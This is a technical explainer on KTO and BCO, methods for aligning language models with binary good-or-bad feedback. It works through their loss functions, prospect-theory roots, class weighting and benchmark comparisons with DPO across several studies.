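The derivation also contains $\beta \log Z(x)$, a term that cancels in DPO but not for single responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it from the reference point by assuming that it averages to zero over all prompts. KTO's formula is exact only if the term is also zero for the particular prompt, but $Z(x)$ is larger for prompts on which the reference model's answers already earn high rewards. KTO therefore has no built-in correction for easy and hard prompts. If a chatbot writes well and programs badly, as in the example from Jung and colleagues, the loss treats a thumbs-down on a program just like a thumbs-down on a poem.

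### The constant $\beta$ and the two weights

In RLHF, $\beta$ scales the penalty for drifting from the reference model, while in KTO it sets how far a response's log-ratio can move before its label stops having much effect. A lower $\beta$ lets the model move further. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found close to the best setting on most datasets, a good response reaches 95% of its maximum value when its log-ratio is about 29 above the reference point. At $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratio needs to be only about 6 above it.

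Both weights are 1 by default. When one kind of label is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the weights so that

$$1 \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\leq\; \frac{3}{2},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad responses. With 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, for instance, a developer would leave $\lambda_U$ at 1 and set $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. If 9,000 responses were good and 1,000 bad, $\lambda_D$ would stay at 1 and $\lambda_U$ would be between 6 and 9. An earlier version of the paper gave 4/3 as the upper limit, as Hugging Face still does. The range comes from experiments rather than from theory, and the best ratio differed between datasets.

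The weights do more than balance the totals. Suppose many raters label the same response, and a share $g$ of them mark it good. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$ is the same for both labels, so the labels together push the response up if

$$\lambda_D\, g > \lambda_U\,(1-g),$$

and down otherwise. With equal weights, the dividing line is 50% approval. If the weights exactly balance the two classes, it is the average approval in the whole dataset.

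This matters for the lenient rater from the earlier calculation, who marks answer A good 98% of the time and answer B 95% of the time. Equal weights push both answers up strongly. If these are the only possible answers and the reference model writes each half the time, the trained model ends up writing A only about 52% of the time, hardly better than training with tags. If the dataset contains equally many labels for each answer, good labels outnumber bad ones by about 28 to 1, so a developer who balances the classes sets $\lambda_U$ to 28. Training then still pushes A up, but it pushes B down.

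Class weights can correct for a dataset in which people are generally generous, but not for differences between raters or prompts, because the same two weights apply throughout the dataset. They also give each rare label much more weight, so one accidental thumbs-down in this dataset would count as much as 28 thumbs-ups.

### Labels that stop having an effect

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO doesn't learn from good responses with sufficiently low implicit rewards or from bad responses with sufficiently high ones. This follows from the gradient, which approaches zero at both ends of the curve. It never reaches zero, but at a log-ratio of −78 it is about 1/750 of its initial size.

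At the start of training, every log-ratio and the reference point are zero, so every label has its full strength of 0.025. A label on an example the model gets wrong can lose its effect only after other labels have moved that response in the opposite direction.

This can protect the model from mistaken labels. Suppose a user accidentally presses thumbs-up on an insulting answer, while hundreds of other labels teach the model not to insult people. As the insulting answer becomes less likely, the mistaken label has less effect on training. Under DPO, a comparison with the wrong winner would have more effect as the model learned to avoid the supposed winner.

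The same mechanism can make a correct label ineffective. Suppose most refusals in the data are labeled bad because the requests were harmless, but one is labeled good because the request was dangerous. As training makes refusals less likely, this one may become less likely too. Its label then stops having an effect, and the model can't learn the exception from it, unless the model distinguishes the two kinds of request early enough. A correct label can also lose its effect when training has accidentally made a bad response much more likely, which is when a correction would be most useful.

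KTO handles these cases the same way, because its gradient depends only on the label and the log-ratio. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO risks discarding examples that are hard to learn but necessary. They therefore expect DPO to do better when the comparisons have little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better when they are noisy or contradictory enough.

Length also matters. Labels on long responses can lose their effect much sooner than labels on short ones, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. A response of 200 tokens reaches a log-ratio of −78 if the model makes each token about a third less likely than before, while a response of 20 tokens would need each token to become about 50 times less likely.

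### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a larger family of *human-aware losses*, or HALOs, to which KTO belongs. Each member assigns a response the value

$$v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}\,[\,r_\theta(x,y')\,]\big).$$

Here $r_\theta$ is a reward that depends on the model, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses that sets the reference point. The function $v$ must never decrease, and above the reference point it must be *concave*, meaning its slope never increases. Minimising the loss must amount to raising the value of the responses the model should write and lowering the value of the others.

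DPO is a human-aware loss. Its value function is $\log \sigma$, and $Q$ puts all its weight on the losing response. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that the usual form of PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, also belongs to this family of losses. Training with "good" and "bad" tags does not, because it uses the ordinary loss for imitating text. *Humanline* (2025), a paper on the same theory, adds GRPO, a variant of PPO, to the family and describes its members as differing only in their value function and in the responses that set the reference point.

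However, the definition doesn't require loss aversion, because some people and situations don't show it. It also doesn't require diminishing sensitivity to losses, because Kahneman and Tversky had found a minority of people who avoid risk with losses as well as gains. Even a straight line meets the conditions, and for bad responses it gives the reversed loss. A loss can therefore be human-aware in this sense without the curve that makes KTO stable.

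### Equal preferences, different values

Adding the same amount, $h(x)$, to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ leaves the predicted preferences and the best policy unchanged. But Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it can change how much people value the responses, if the reward is bounded and the value function is logistic.

Suppose answers A and B have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference point is 2. A second reward function adds 4 to both:

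| | A's reward | B's reward | A beats B | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| After the shift | 5 | 4 | 73% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The shift turns both answers from losses into gains. Comparisons can't reveal this change, so a method that fits the comparisons perfectly may still not maximise the value people get. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that methods such as KTO, which maximise value directly, may therefore do better when people judge open-ended answers.

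The proof is sound under its assumptions, but it supports KTO less than this suggests. The proof requires a reference point that doesn't move by the same amount as the rewards. If people judged an answer against the average reward for answers to the same prompt, that average would also rise by 4, and the values wouldn't change. KTO also doesn't measure $h(x)$. Its outcome is the log-ratio between two models, and both reward functions lead to the same best policy and therefore the same log-ratios.

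The shift also never changes which answer to a given prompt is best. It matters only if the model has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another, for example because it is too small to answer both well. In the table, choosing A instead of B adds 0.15 to the value before the shift and 0.07 after it, so a model that maximised value would put more effort into prompts without the shift.

### Contradictory preferences

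Another theorem concerns raters who disagree. Suppose that for some prompt, a share $p > 1/2$ of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. DPO trains on these comparisons, while KTO trains on two labels from each comparison, good for the winner and bad for the loser.

Setting the derivative of DPO's loss to zero gives the best policy for this prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

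If the reference model prefers B strongly enough, the trained model will still write B more often, against the majority. KTO's loss for the prompt, with equal weights of $\lambda$, is

$$\lambda + \lambda\,(2p-1)\,\big[\sigma(u_B) - \sigma(u_A)\big],$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the answers' log-ratios minus the reference point, multiplied by $\beta$. Since $2p - 1$ is positive, the loss always falls when A becomes more likely or B less likely. The best policy therefore always writes A.

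The difference depends on the size of the majority and on the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no other possible answers, the best policies write A with these probabilities:

| Raters who prefer A | DPO, reference model writes A 50% of the time | DPO, reference model writes A 1% of the time | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 1.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 98% | 37% | 100% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

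DPO thus goes against the majority only when the vote is close or the reference model rarely produces the popular answer. Both cases are plausible, since raters fairly often split almost evenly on a question, and a reference model may well give an excellent answer only 1% of the time.

But a policy that always follows the majority treats a majority of 51% like one of 99%, so it loses the information about how divided people are. If 49% of users would rather have a short answer to some question, none of them will get one. The same people may also be in the minority on many questions, for example because they share a dialect or a religion. Ethayarajh and colleagues raise this fairness problem themselves. DPO at this value of $\beta$ is only slightly better for the minority, since with a neutral reference model it gives the answer preferred by a 60% majority 98% of the time.

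The theorem also describes the result of unlimited training on a single prompt, whereas developers stop earlier and use the same parameters for every prompt. It requires equal weights as well. By the rule for class weights above, if $\lambda_D$ is 1.5 and $\lambda_U$ is 1, the top of the recommended range, training pushes an answer up whenever more than 40% of its labels are good. If 55% of raters prefer A, training then pushes both answers up, and an initially neutral model would settle on giving A about 75% of the time. A developer who follows the paper's advice on weights may therefore get a mix of both answers when the majority is narrow.

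Finally, the labels in the theorem come from comparisons, so anyone who gives A a good label also gives B a bad one. Raters who saw one answer at a time might approve of both. Two people who disagree about which answer is better often agree on whether each is acceptable, and then KTO has no contradiction to resolve.

### How much of prospect theory is left

KTO keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity but omits loss aversion by default. The logistic curve is symmetric around its centre, so at equal weights, rising 3 above the reference point adds 0.074 to the value, and falling 3 below it subtracts the same amount. For Tversky and Kahneman's median student, the loss would count 2.25 times as much as the gain.

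A developer could give bad responses 2.25 times the weight of good ones. On balanced data, the ratio of the total weight on good responses to the total weight on bad ones would then be 0.44, well below the recommended minimum of 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the recommended range makes the value function more sensitive to gains than to losses, the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman found. They suggest a higher weight for bad responses when avoiding bad outcomes is especially important, but that choice would be based on the task rather than on evidence about how people perceive text.

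Even unequal weights wouldn't reproduce loss aversion exactly. Prospect theory applies $\lambda$ to outcomes below the reference point, whereas KTO assigns weights by label. A response labeled good with a log-ratio of −78 is far below the reference point but still gets the weight for good responses.

Later descriptions often overlook this. Hugging Face describes the weighting as asymmetric "to reflect human loss aversion", although both weights in its software are 1 by default and its advice favours good responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, but then lists equal default weights. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the loss aversion to the curve, which it says flattens asymmetrically. But KTO's gradient contains $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, which is the same for $z$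 and $-z$, so the curve flattens equally on both sides.

Sensitivity also diminishes far more sharply in KTO than in the original theory. Tversky and Kahneman's curve, with an exponent of 0.88, is nearly straight. Its slope 80 units below the reference point is still 59% of its slope one unit below. For KTO's curve at $\beta = 0.1$, the figure is 0.13%. A version of KTO with the original curve would therefore keep learning from the mistaken thumbs-up on the insulting answer. KTO's resistance to wrong labels comes from the logistic function, which Ethayarajh and colleagues chose because it was easier to optimise.

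The KTO loss also leaves out prospect theory's account of how people perceive probability, on the grounds that people never see the full range of what a model might write. *Humanline* restores it and proposes training on responses chosen to match people's distorted sense of how likely the model is to write them.

The outcome KTO uses has a more basic problem. The students Tversky and Kahneman studied knew how much money they stood to win or lose. KTO applies a curve for human judgement to how much more likely training has made an answer, which a rater does not know and so cannot judge. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and leave open which function would describe that better. They also do not claim that KTO is the best human-aware loss. The abstract of the conference version,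 *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024), concludes that no single loss is best everywhere and that the choice should depend on the setting.

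## How KTO performs against training on comparisons

KTO's loss is only loosely based on how people judge text, but it could still train good models. Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected binary labels to make up for their weaker signal by being more plentiful, but in their experiments KTO matched or beat DPO even when both were trained on the same data. Nearly all of that data came from comparisons that the researchers had split into binary labels, so the experiments test the loss better than they test binary labels.

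### The first tests, on Pythia and Llama models

The team trained seven models from two openly available families, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion). The training data combined three collections of comparisons. In Anthropic-HH, people judged a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAssistant contains volunteers' conversations, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset comes from Reddit. Some models first went through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good responses, in this case a selection of those preferred in the comparisons.

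For each test prompt, GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answer with the response that SFT would have used as an example, judging them on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. People had written many of the example responses, so a win rate of 50% was hard to reach.

One of the methods in the first round was a deliberately crude form of PPO. PPO normally has the language model write new responses during training and a reward model score them. This *offline PPO* did neither. It used only the responses in the data and gave each winner a reward of $+1$ and each loser a reward of $-1$. For each token, it maximised

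$$\min\big(q A,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\, 0.25,\, 4)\, A\big),$$

where $q$ is the token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The advantage $A$ is positive if the outcome was better than a small network had predicted, and negative if it was worse. The clip function keeps $q$ between 0.25 and 4. Training therefore stops raising a token with a positive advantage once it is four times as likely as before, and stops lowering a token with a negative advantage once it is a quarter as likely. As in KTO, a label can push only so far, though here the limit applies to single tokens.

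Offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it fell well behind. Ethayarajh and colleagues took this as a sign that a good-or-bad signal might be enough, given the right loss. But no method improved noticeably on SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the ties among those models are weak evidence for this. Offline PPO matched DPO on two of the three larger models. It was also unstable and sensitive to its settings.

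After SFT, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size, including 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO outperformed DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. KTO was the only method that performed about as well without SFT as with it on Llama-13B and Llama-30B.

Length is part of the explanation. Without SFT, models trained with DPO rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO kept answers about as long as before. A judge that favors concise answers will give rambling ones lower scores. Later tests on newer models suggest that developers can't always skip SFT. Llama-3 8B did about as well without it, but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct fell from 32.4% to 20.4% on BigBench-Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

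The researchers trained every method with DPO's default learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They found that KTO usually works best with steps 2 to 10 times as large, so these results may understate how well KTO can perform. They also took DPO's other settings from the original DPO paper, which may not have been the best settings for these data.

The strongest result comes from human judges, so it doesn't depend on an automated judge. Workers at an annotation company compared reference answers from OpenAssistant with answers from two versions of Mistral-7B, one trained with KTO and the other with DPO. The KTO model won 72.9% of its 214 comparisons and the DPO model won 62.1% of another 214, and the difference was statistically significant. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. The test covered only one base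 model and one dataset, and the judges never compared the KTO and DPO models directly.

### Which parts of the loss matter

The largest gap between the methods came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by a language model. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, called Zephyr-β-SFT, on it for one pass through the data. They also changed parts of the KTO loss to see which ones mattered. GSM8K consists of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to those of a reference model:

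| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| KTO, concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
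| KTO, straight line as value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 questions. If so, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 5 points. Chance is then unlikely to explain KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO, but it could easily explain the 4-point loss when the reference point is fixed at zero. DPO beat KTO on one of the six tests, a set of questions in several languages, by 36.5 to 31.2.

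The most informative version is the concave one, which replaces KTO's S-shaped curve with $\log \sigma$, the value function of DPO, so that the model still gets a strong update from a response it gets wrong. With this change, KTO scored almost the same as DPO on all the measures in the table. Most of KTO's advantage here therefore seems to come from the shape of the curve rather than from single labels. The straight line, which amounts to the reversed loss for bad responses, left the model almost unable to do the BBH tasks.

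KTO's results also depend on the weights given to good and bad responses. Raising the weight of good responses from 1 to 1.33, which is within the recommended range, lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 45.4, a drop equal to most of KTO's lead over DPO on this test. Lowering the weight to 0.5 reduced the score to 30.5, far below the model's score before training.

### Turning comparisons into labels

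Suppose raters rank four answers to one prompt from A (best) to D (worst), which gives six comparisons. If a developer labels the winner of each comparison good and the loser bad, A gets three good labels, B gets two good and one bad, C gets one good and two bad, and D gets three bad. With equal weights, KTO follows the majority of each answer's labels, so it makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, whether all four answers are excellent or all four are useless.

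DPO would treat these four answers similarly, since it also lowers the probability of the losing answers relative to the winning ones. But the converted labels seem to indicate whether an answer is acceptable, which comparisons can't establish.

The losing answer in a comparison is often decent. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), who propose another training method in *SLIME*, describe losing answers as "often fluent and partially correct" and warn that sharply lowering their probability can damage a model's grammar and reasoning. In a project on medical chatbots, *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), researchers rewrote doctors' replies in a more soothing tone, then trained with KTO on the rewrites as good responses and the originals as bad ones. This labeled the doctors' sound advice as bad because a more soothing version existed.

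Ethayarajh and colleagues expected a more careful conversion to work better but left it to future work. For scores, they suggested labelling responses above some threshold good and the rest bad, and giving extreme scores more weight. That would at least let two good answers to the same prompt both be labelled good.

### Does the training data have to be paired?

Every good response in these experiments was originally paired with a bad one, so KTO might have benefited from the pairing. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two tests to rule this out.

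In the first, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the good responses from Llama-7B's training data and kept all the bad ones, so most bad responses were no longer paired with a good one. To compensate, they gave each remaining good response 13.33 times the weight of a bad one. KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the comparisons. However, this was one of the model sizes at which training on feedback had barely improved on SFT, so DPO was not hard to beat.

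In the second test, they trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant and kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 again compared the answers with reference answers:

| Training | Win rate, with 90% margin of error |
|---|---|
| None on OpenAssistant | 0.525 ± 0.037 |
| DPO | 0.600 ± 0.037 |
| KTO, all responses | 0.652 ± 0.036 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 0.631 ± 0.036 |

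KTO with one response per prompt beat DPO by 0.031, but the margin of error for a difference between two such figures is about 0.05. The data fit a small advantage for either method or no difference, although Ethayarajh and colleagues write that KTO "still outperforms DPO". KTO still did about as well as DPO with 28% of the responses, which is impressive.

Both tests show that KTO doesn't need to see the two responses together. But the labels still came from comparisons, and deleting one response doesn't change how the other got its label. In terms of the threshold model from earlier, the other response's reward takes the place of the threshold:

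$$P(\text{good} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $y'$ is the response on the other side. On a hard prompt, both responses tend to be poor, so the threshold is low too, and exactly half the labels for each pair are good. If a chatbot writes well and programs badly, as in the example from Jung and colleagues, its poems and its programs still get equal shares of good labels. Randomly discarding responses does not bring the problem back, because it thins out the labels on every subject at about the same rate.

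Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, went further than the 90% test and discarded 99% of one kind of label from Anthropic-HH before training Pythia-6.9B. KTO had a win rate of 48.33% with only 1% of the bad responses left, but just 22.56% with only 1% of the good responses left, and in the second case the model produced many repeated and meaningless words. They had already tried stronger values of $\beta$ without success. They concluded that a model learns what to do more easily than it unlearns what not to do. If so, a chatbot whose users mostly press thumbs-up has the less harmful kind of imbalance.

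Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested partial pairing in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, though with their own loss for single labels instead of KTO. When they hid one response from every pair, their version of Llama-3-8B won 48.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user questions, compared with 52.1% for full pairs and 36.1% before training. Its score on mathematics problems went up slightly. Hiding responses also halves the data, so the smaller dataset, rather than the lack of pairs, may explain the lower win rate. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure only simulates unpaired data and may not reflect real use.

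Thumbs from real users, by contrast, depend on each user's rating threshold and on the difficulty of the request, and most answers get no label. The tests in the KTO paper include none of these conditions, so they don't show how well KTO works under them. KTO doesn't correct for how easy or hard a prompt is, which does no harm with converted labels but might with thumbs.

### Independent comparisons with DPO

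Ethayarajh and colleagues advise using KTO when the labels are already binary. For comparisons, they recommend DPO if the data is clean and KTO if it is noisy, but other teams' results only partly support this second rule.

Mao and colleagues compared models that another team had trained after searching for good settings for each method. For every prompt, the model had written five answers, a reward model had scored them, and the training pair consisted of the best and the worst. Labels made this way should contradict each other less than the judgements of many different people. The table gives the Arena-Hard win rate, adjusted for length, and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and MMLU-redux, a test of general knowledge:

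| Model and test | Before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 33.9 | 60.4 | 45.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 78.5 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-redux | 62.4 | 56.4 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.2 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 42.7 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-redux | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.8 |

For Llama-3-8B, DPO was far better at answering users' questions, as the rule about noise predicts. KTO was ahead on mathematics and general knowledge, but mostly because DPO lowered those scores while KTO hardly changed them. On Zephyr, by contrast, KTO raised the GSM8K score by 14.5 points and DPO left it almost unchanged. The two methods nearly tied on Mistral-7B, even though its training pairs also came from a reward model, so low noise doesn't guarantee a large advantage for DPO.

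Guo and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ for each method, from 0.1 down to 0.001. On Pythia-6.9B with Anthropic-HH, KTO clearly beat DPO in win rate, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, and its answers were closer to a reasonable length. Human judges of the Anthropic-HH answers often disagree, so this result also fits the rule. But Jung and colleagues found that KTO did worse than DPO on the same dataset. KTO also didn't always keep answers short. In Guo's experiment with $\beta = 0.1$, their average length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 during training, and the win rate fell by 6.64 percentage points.

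When Guo and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the results were mixed:

| Best result over five values of $\beta$ | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 19.80 | 14.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 18.36 | 17.39 |
| MT-Bench, conversation quality | 5.52 | 5.98 |
| ARC, science questions | 61.77 | 55.38 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 19.22 | 25.69 |
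| TruthfulQA, avoiding common falsehoods | 43.45 | 41.00 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 32.04 | 33.04 |

This setup is close to the Zephyr experiment, in which KTO won 12.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO won 7.8%, but here DPO has the higher win rate. The two teams formed their training pairs and ran their tests separately, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the reversal suggests that some of KTO's lead in the original paper came from settings that didn't suit DPO.

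DPO also did better than KTO in a study of mathematical reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, in which a stronger model had written the preferred solution and a weaker model the rejected one. DPO "consistently outperformed KTO" in their early tests, and they used only DPO from then on. This is evidence against expecting KTO to be better at mathematics in general, but the result could depend on the learning rate, since KTO usually works best with a higher one than DPO.

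The training that comes before can matter as much as the choice between the two methods. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one kind of text and tested them on the same kind and on another. For summaries, the comparisons were about Reddit posts and the new kind of text was news articles. For question answering, the comparisons came from a forum about engineering and the new questions from one about cooking. They varied which texts the models had imitated during SFT. GPT-5-nano compared the results with reference responses, and these are some of the win rates:

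| Texts used for SFT | Summaries of news, Llama: DPO / KTO | Engineering answers, Llama: DPO / KTO | Engineering answers, OLMo: DPO / KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 / 41.0 | 60.7 / 64.2 | 60.3 / 61.3 |
| The kind in the comparisons | 38.3 / 51.1 | 64.0 / 61.0 | 60.0 / 62.7 |
| Both kinds | 68.5 / 55.4 | 59.4 / 62.2 | 59.1 / 55.4 |
| Only the new kind | 56.8 / 56.4 | 59.3 / 63.2 | 60.2 / 56.3 |

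For news summaries, the better method depends on the SFT. DPO leads by 17 points without SFT, KTO leads by 13 points after SFT on Reddit summaries, and DPO leads again after SFT on both kinds of text. DPO's lead in the first row is a counterexample to the idea that KTO works better than DPO without SFT. For engineering answers, most gaps are only a few points, and the better method often differs between the two models in the same row.

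These four comparisons all used models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the claim that KTO keeps up with DPO at 13 and 30 billion still depends on the Llama experiments in the original paper.

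## 2024 to 2026: other ways to train on good-or-bad labels

KTO's loss comes from a theory of how people value money, and it does not correct for how easy or hard a prompt is. Binary classifier optimization (BCO), also proposed in 2024 by Jung and colleagues, starts from DPO instead. It treats the language model as a classifier that tells good responses from bad ones. Jung and colleagues prove that the classifier's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classifier trains without the comparisons that DPO needs.

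### A classifier made from the implicit reward

A classifier for binary labels usually computes a score and turns it into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$. Its loss, the *cross-entropy*, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. In BCO, the score is the response's implicit reward $r_\theta(x,y)$, here including the factor $\beta$, so there is no separate network to train. If a response has a reward of 2, the predicted probability that its label is good is 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the label is good and 2.13 if it is bad.

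Suppose a prompt has a good response with reward $r_w$ and a bad one with reward $r_l$. Their cross-entropies add up to

$$-\log \sigma(r_w) - \log \sigma(-r_l) = \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)} + e^{-r_w} + e^{r_l}\Big).$$

The DPO loss for the same pair is $\log\big(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}\big)$. It lacks the last two terms, which are positive, so the cross-entropy is always larger.

This is useful because the left side of the formula has one part for the good response and another for the bad one. A developer can average the first part over all good responses and the second over all bad ones, without pairing them. The bound still holds for these averages if the good and bad responses come from the same mix of prompts.

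### The reward shift

An upper bound can be too loose to be of any use. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, while the cross-entropy also depends on where they lie relative to zero:

| Rewards of the good and the bad response | DPO loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy after the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.127 | 2.145 | 0.627 |
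| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.313 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

Adding 3 to both rewards in the first row gives the second row. The DPO loss stays the same, but the cross-entropy more than triples, because the classifier now predicts a good label for the bad response. Moving from the second row to the third would lower the cross-entropy from 2.145 to 0.948 but raise the DPO loss from 0.127 to 0.313, so training on the cross-entropy alone can make a model worse by DPO's standard.

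BCO therefore subtracts a number $\delta$ from every reward before calculating the loss. The two extra terms become $e^{-(r_w - \delta)} + e^{r_l - \delta}$, and Jung and colleagues show that their sum is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. For the second row, the midpoint is 3, which brings the cross-entropy back to 0.627. With unpaired data, BCO uses the midpoint between the average rewards of the good and bad responses, tracked as a running average during training. KTO instead estimates its reference point from mismatched prompts and responses.

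A single shift works only if all prompts need about the same one. Suppose the good and bad responses to a cooking question have rewards of 1 and −1, and those to a programming question have rewards of 7 and 5. The shared shift is 3, the average of all four. Subtracting it gives −2 and −4 for cooking and 4 and 2 for programming, and the cross-entropy is 2.145 for each question. Separate shifts of 0 for cooking and 6 for programming would reduce both to 0.627. With the shared shift, training works almost entirely by making the good response more likely on the cooking question and the bad response less likely on the programming question.

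The threshold model of a rater shows what the right shift would be. A rater with threshold $t$ marks a response good with probability $\sigma(r - t)$, and by DPO's formula the rater's reward $r$ equals the implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The classifier would therefore match the rater exactly if

$$\delta = t - \beta \log Z(x).$$

Both terms can vary by prompt, and $t$ can also vary by rater. BCO replaces all these values with one number. If a prompt has only one labelled response, we can't tell from the data whether the response's reward is high because the response is good or because the prompt needs a larger shift.

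BCO also differs from KTO in how it treats examples the model gets wrong. With $z = r_\theta - \delta$, a good label pushes a response up with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-z)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $z = -8$, this is 0.100, as in DPO, while KTO's push is 0.00003. A mistaken thumbs-up on an insulting answer therefore keeps its full effect in BCO, but so does a correct label on an unusual example. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with $\log \sigma$, they in effect combined BCO's loss with KTO's reference point. The result was close to DPO's on most of their tests, as one would expect from the proof.

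### When good and bad labels come from different tasks

The bound requires the same mix of prompts for both labels. Users' thumbs don't provide it if a chatbot writes well and programs badly, as in the earlier example. The preprint version of BCO corrects for this by giving each bad response the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)},$$

where $p_+(x)$ is how common the prompt is among the thumbs-up and $p_-(x)$ how common it is among the thumbs-down. With this weight, the full loss is

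$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \sigma(r_\theta - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[w(x)\, \log \sigma(\delta - r_\theta)\big].$$

Almost every prompt in such data is unique, so nobody can estimate how common a prompt is by counting. Jung and colleagues trained a second, much smaller classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether its label was good or bad. If good and bad labels are equally numerous, the weight is the predicted probability of a good label divided by that of a bad one. The classifier combines a ready-made model, which turns text into a list of numbers, with eight simple regressions on those numbers.

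Suppose there are 1,000 thumbs-up, 800 for writing and 200 for code, and 1,000 thumbs-down, 200 for writing and 800 for code. Each thumbs-down for writing gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and each thumbs-down for code gets $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The weighted thumbs-down then count as 800 for writing and 200 for code, the same as the thumbs-up, so the model can no longer reduce its loss by treating everything that looks like code as bad.

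This weighting has two drawbacks. A few of the 1,000 thumbs-down count for so much that, by the usual formula for weighted samples, the whole set is only about as precise as 308 equally weighted ones. The model also learns least from complaints about code, although it does worst on code. A developer could instead weight the good responses by the inverse ratio, which would match them to the thumbs-down and emphasize code.

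### BCO's results

Jung and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They report that BCO performs on par with DPO on comparisons split into labels, and that it works consistently across four base models and three datasets. One dataset has prompts from real users, with ratings on a five-point scale. This is closer to ordinary use than split comparisons are, but the ratings are not thumbs-up labels given by the users themselves.

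The 2024 preprint tested two base models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, and simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from an existing dataset. It presented the shift and the reweighting as BCO's two main techniques, but the abstract of the 2025 version mentions only the shift, so the evidence on reweighting comes from the preprint.

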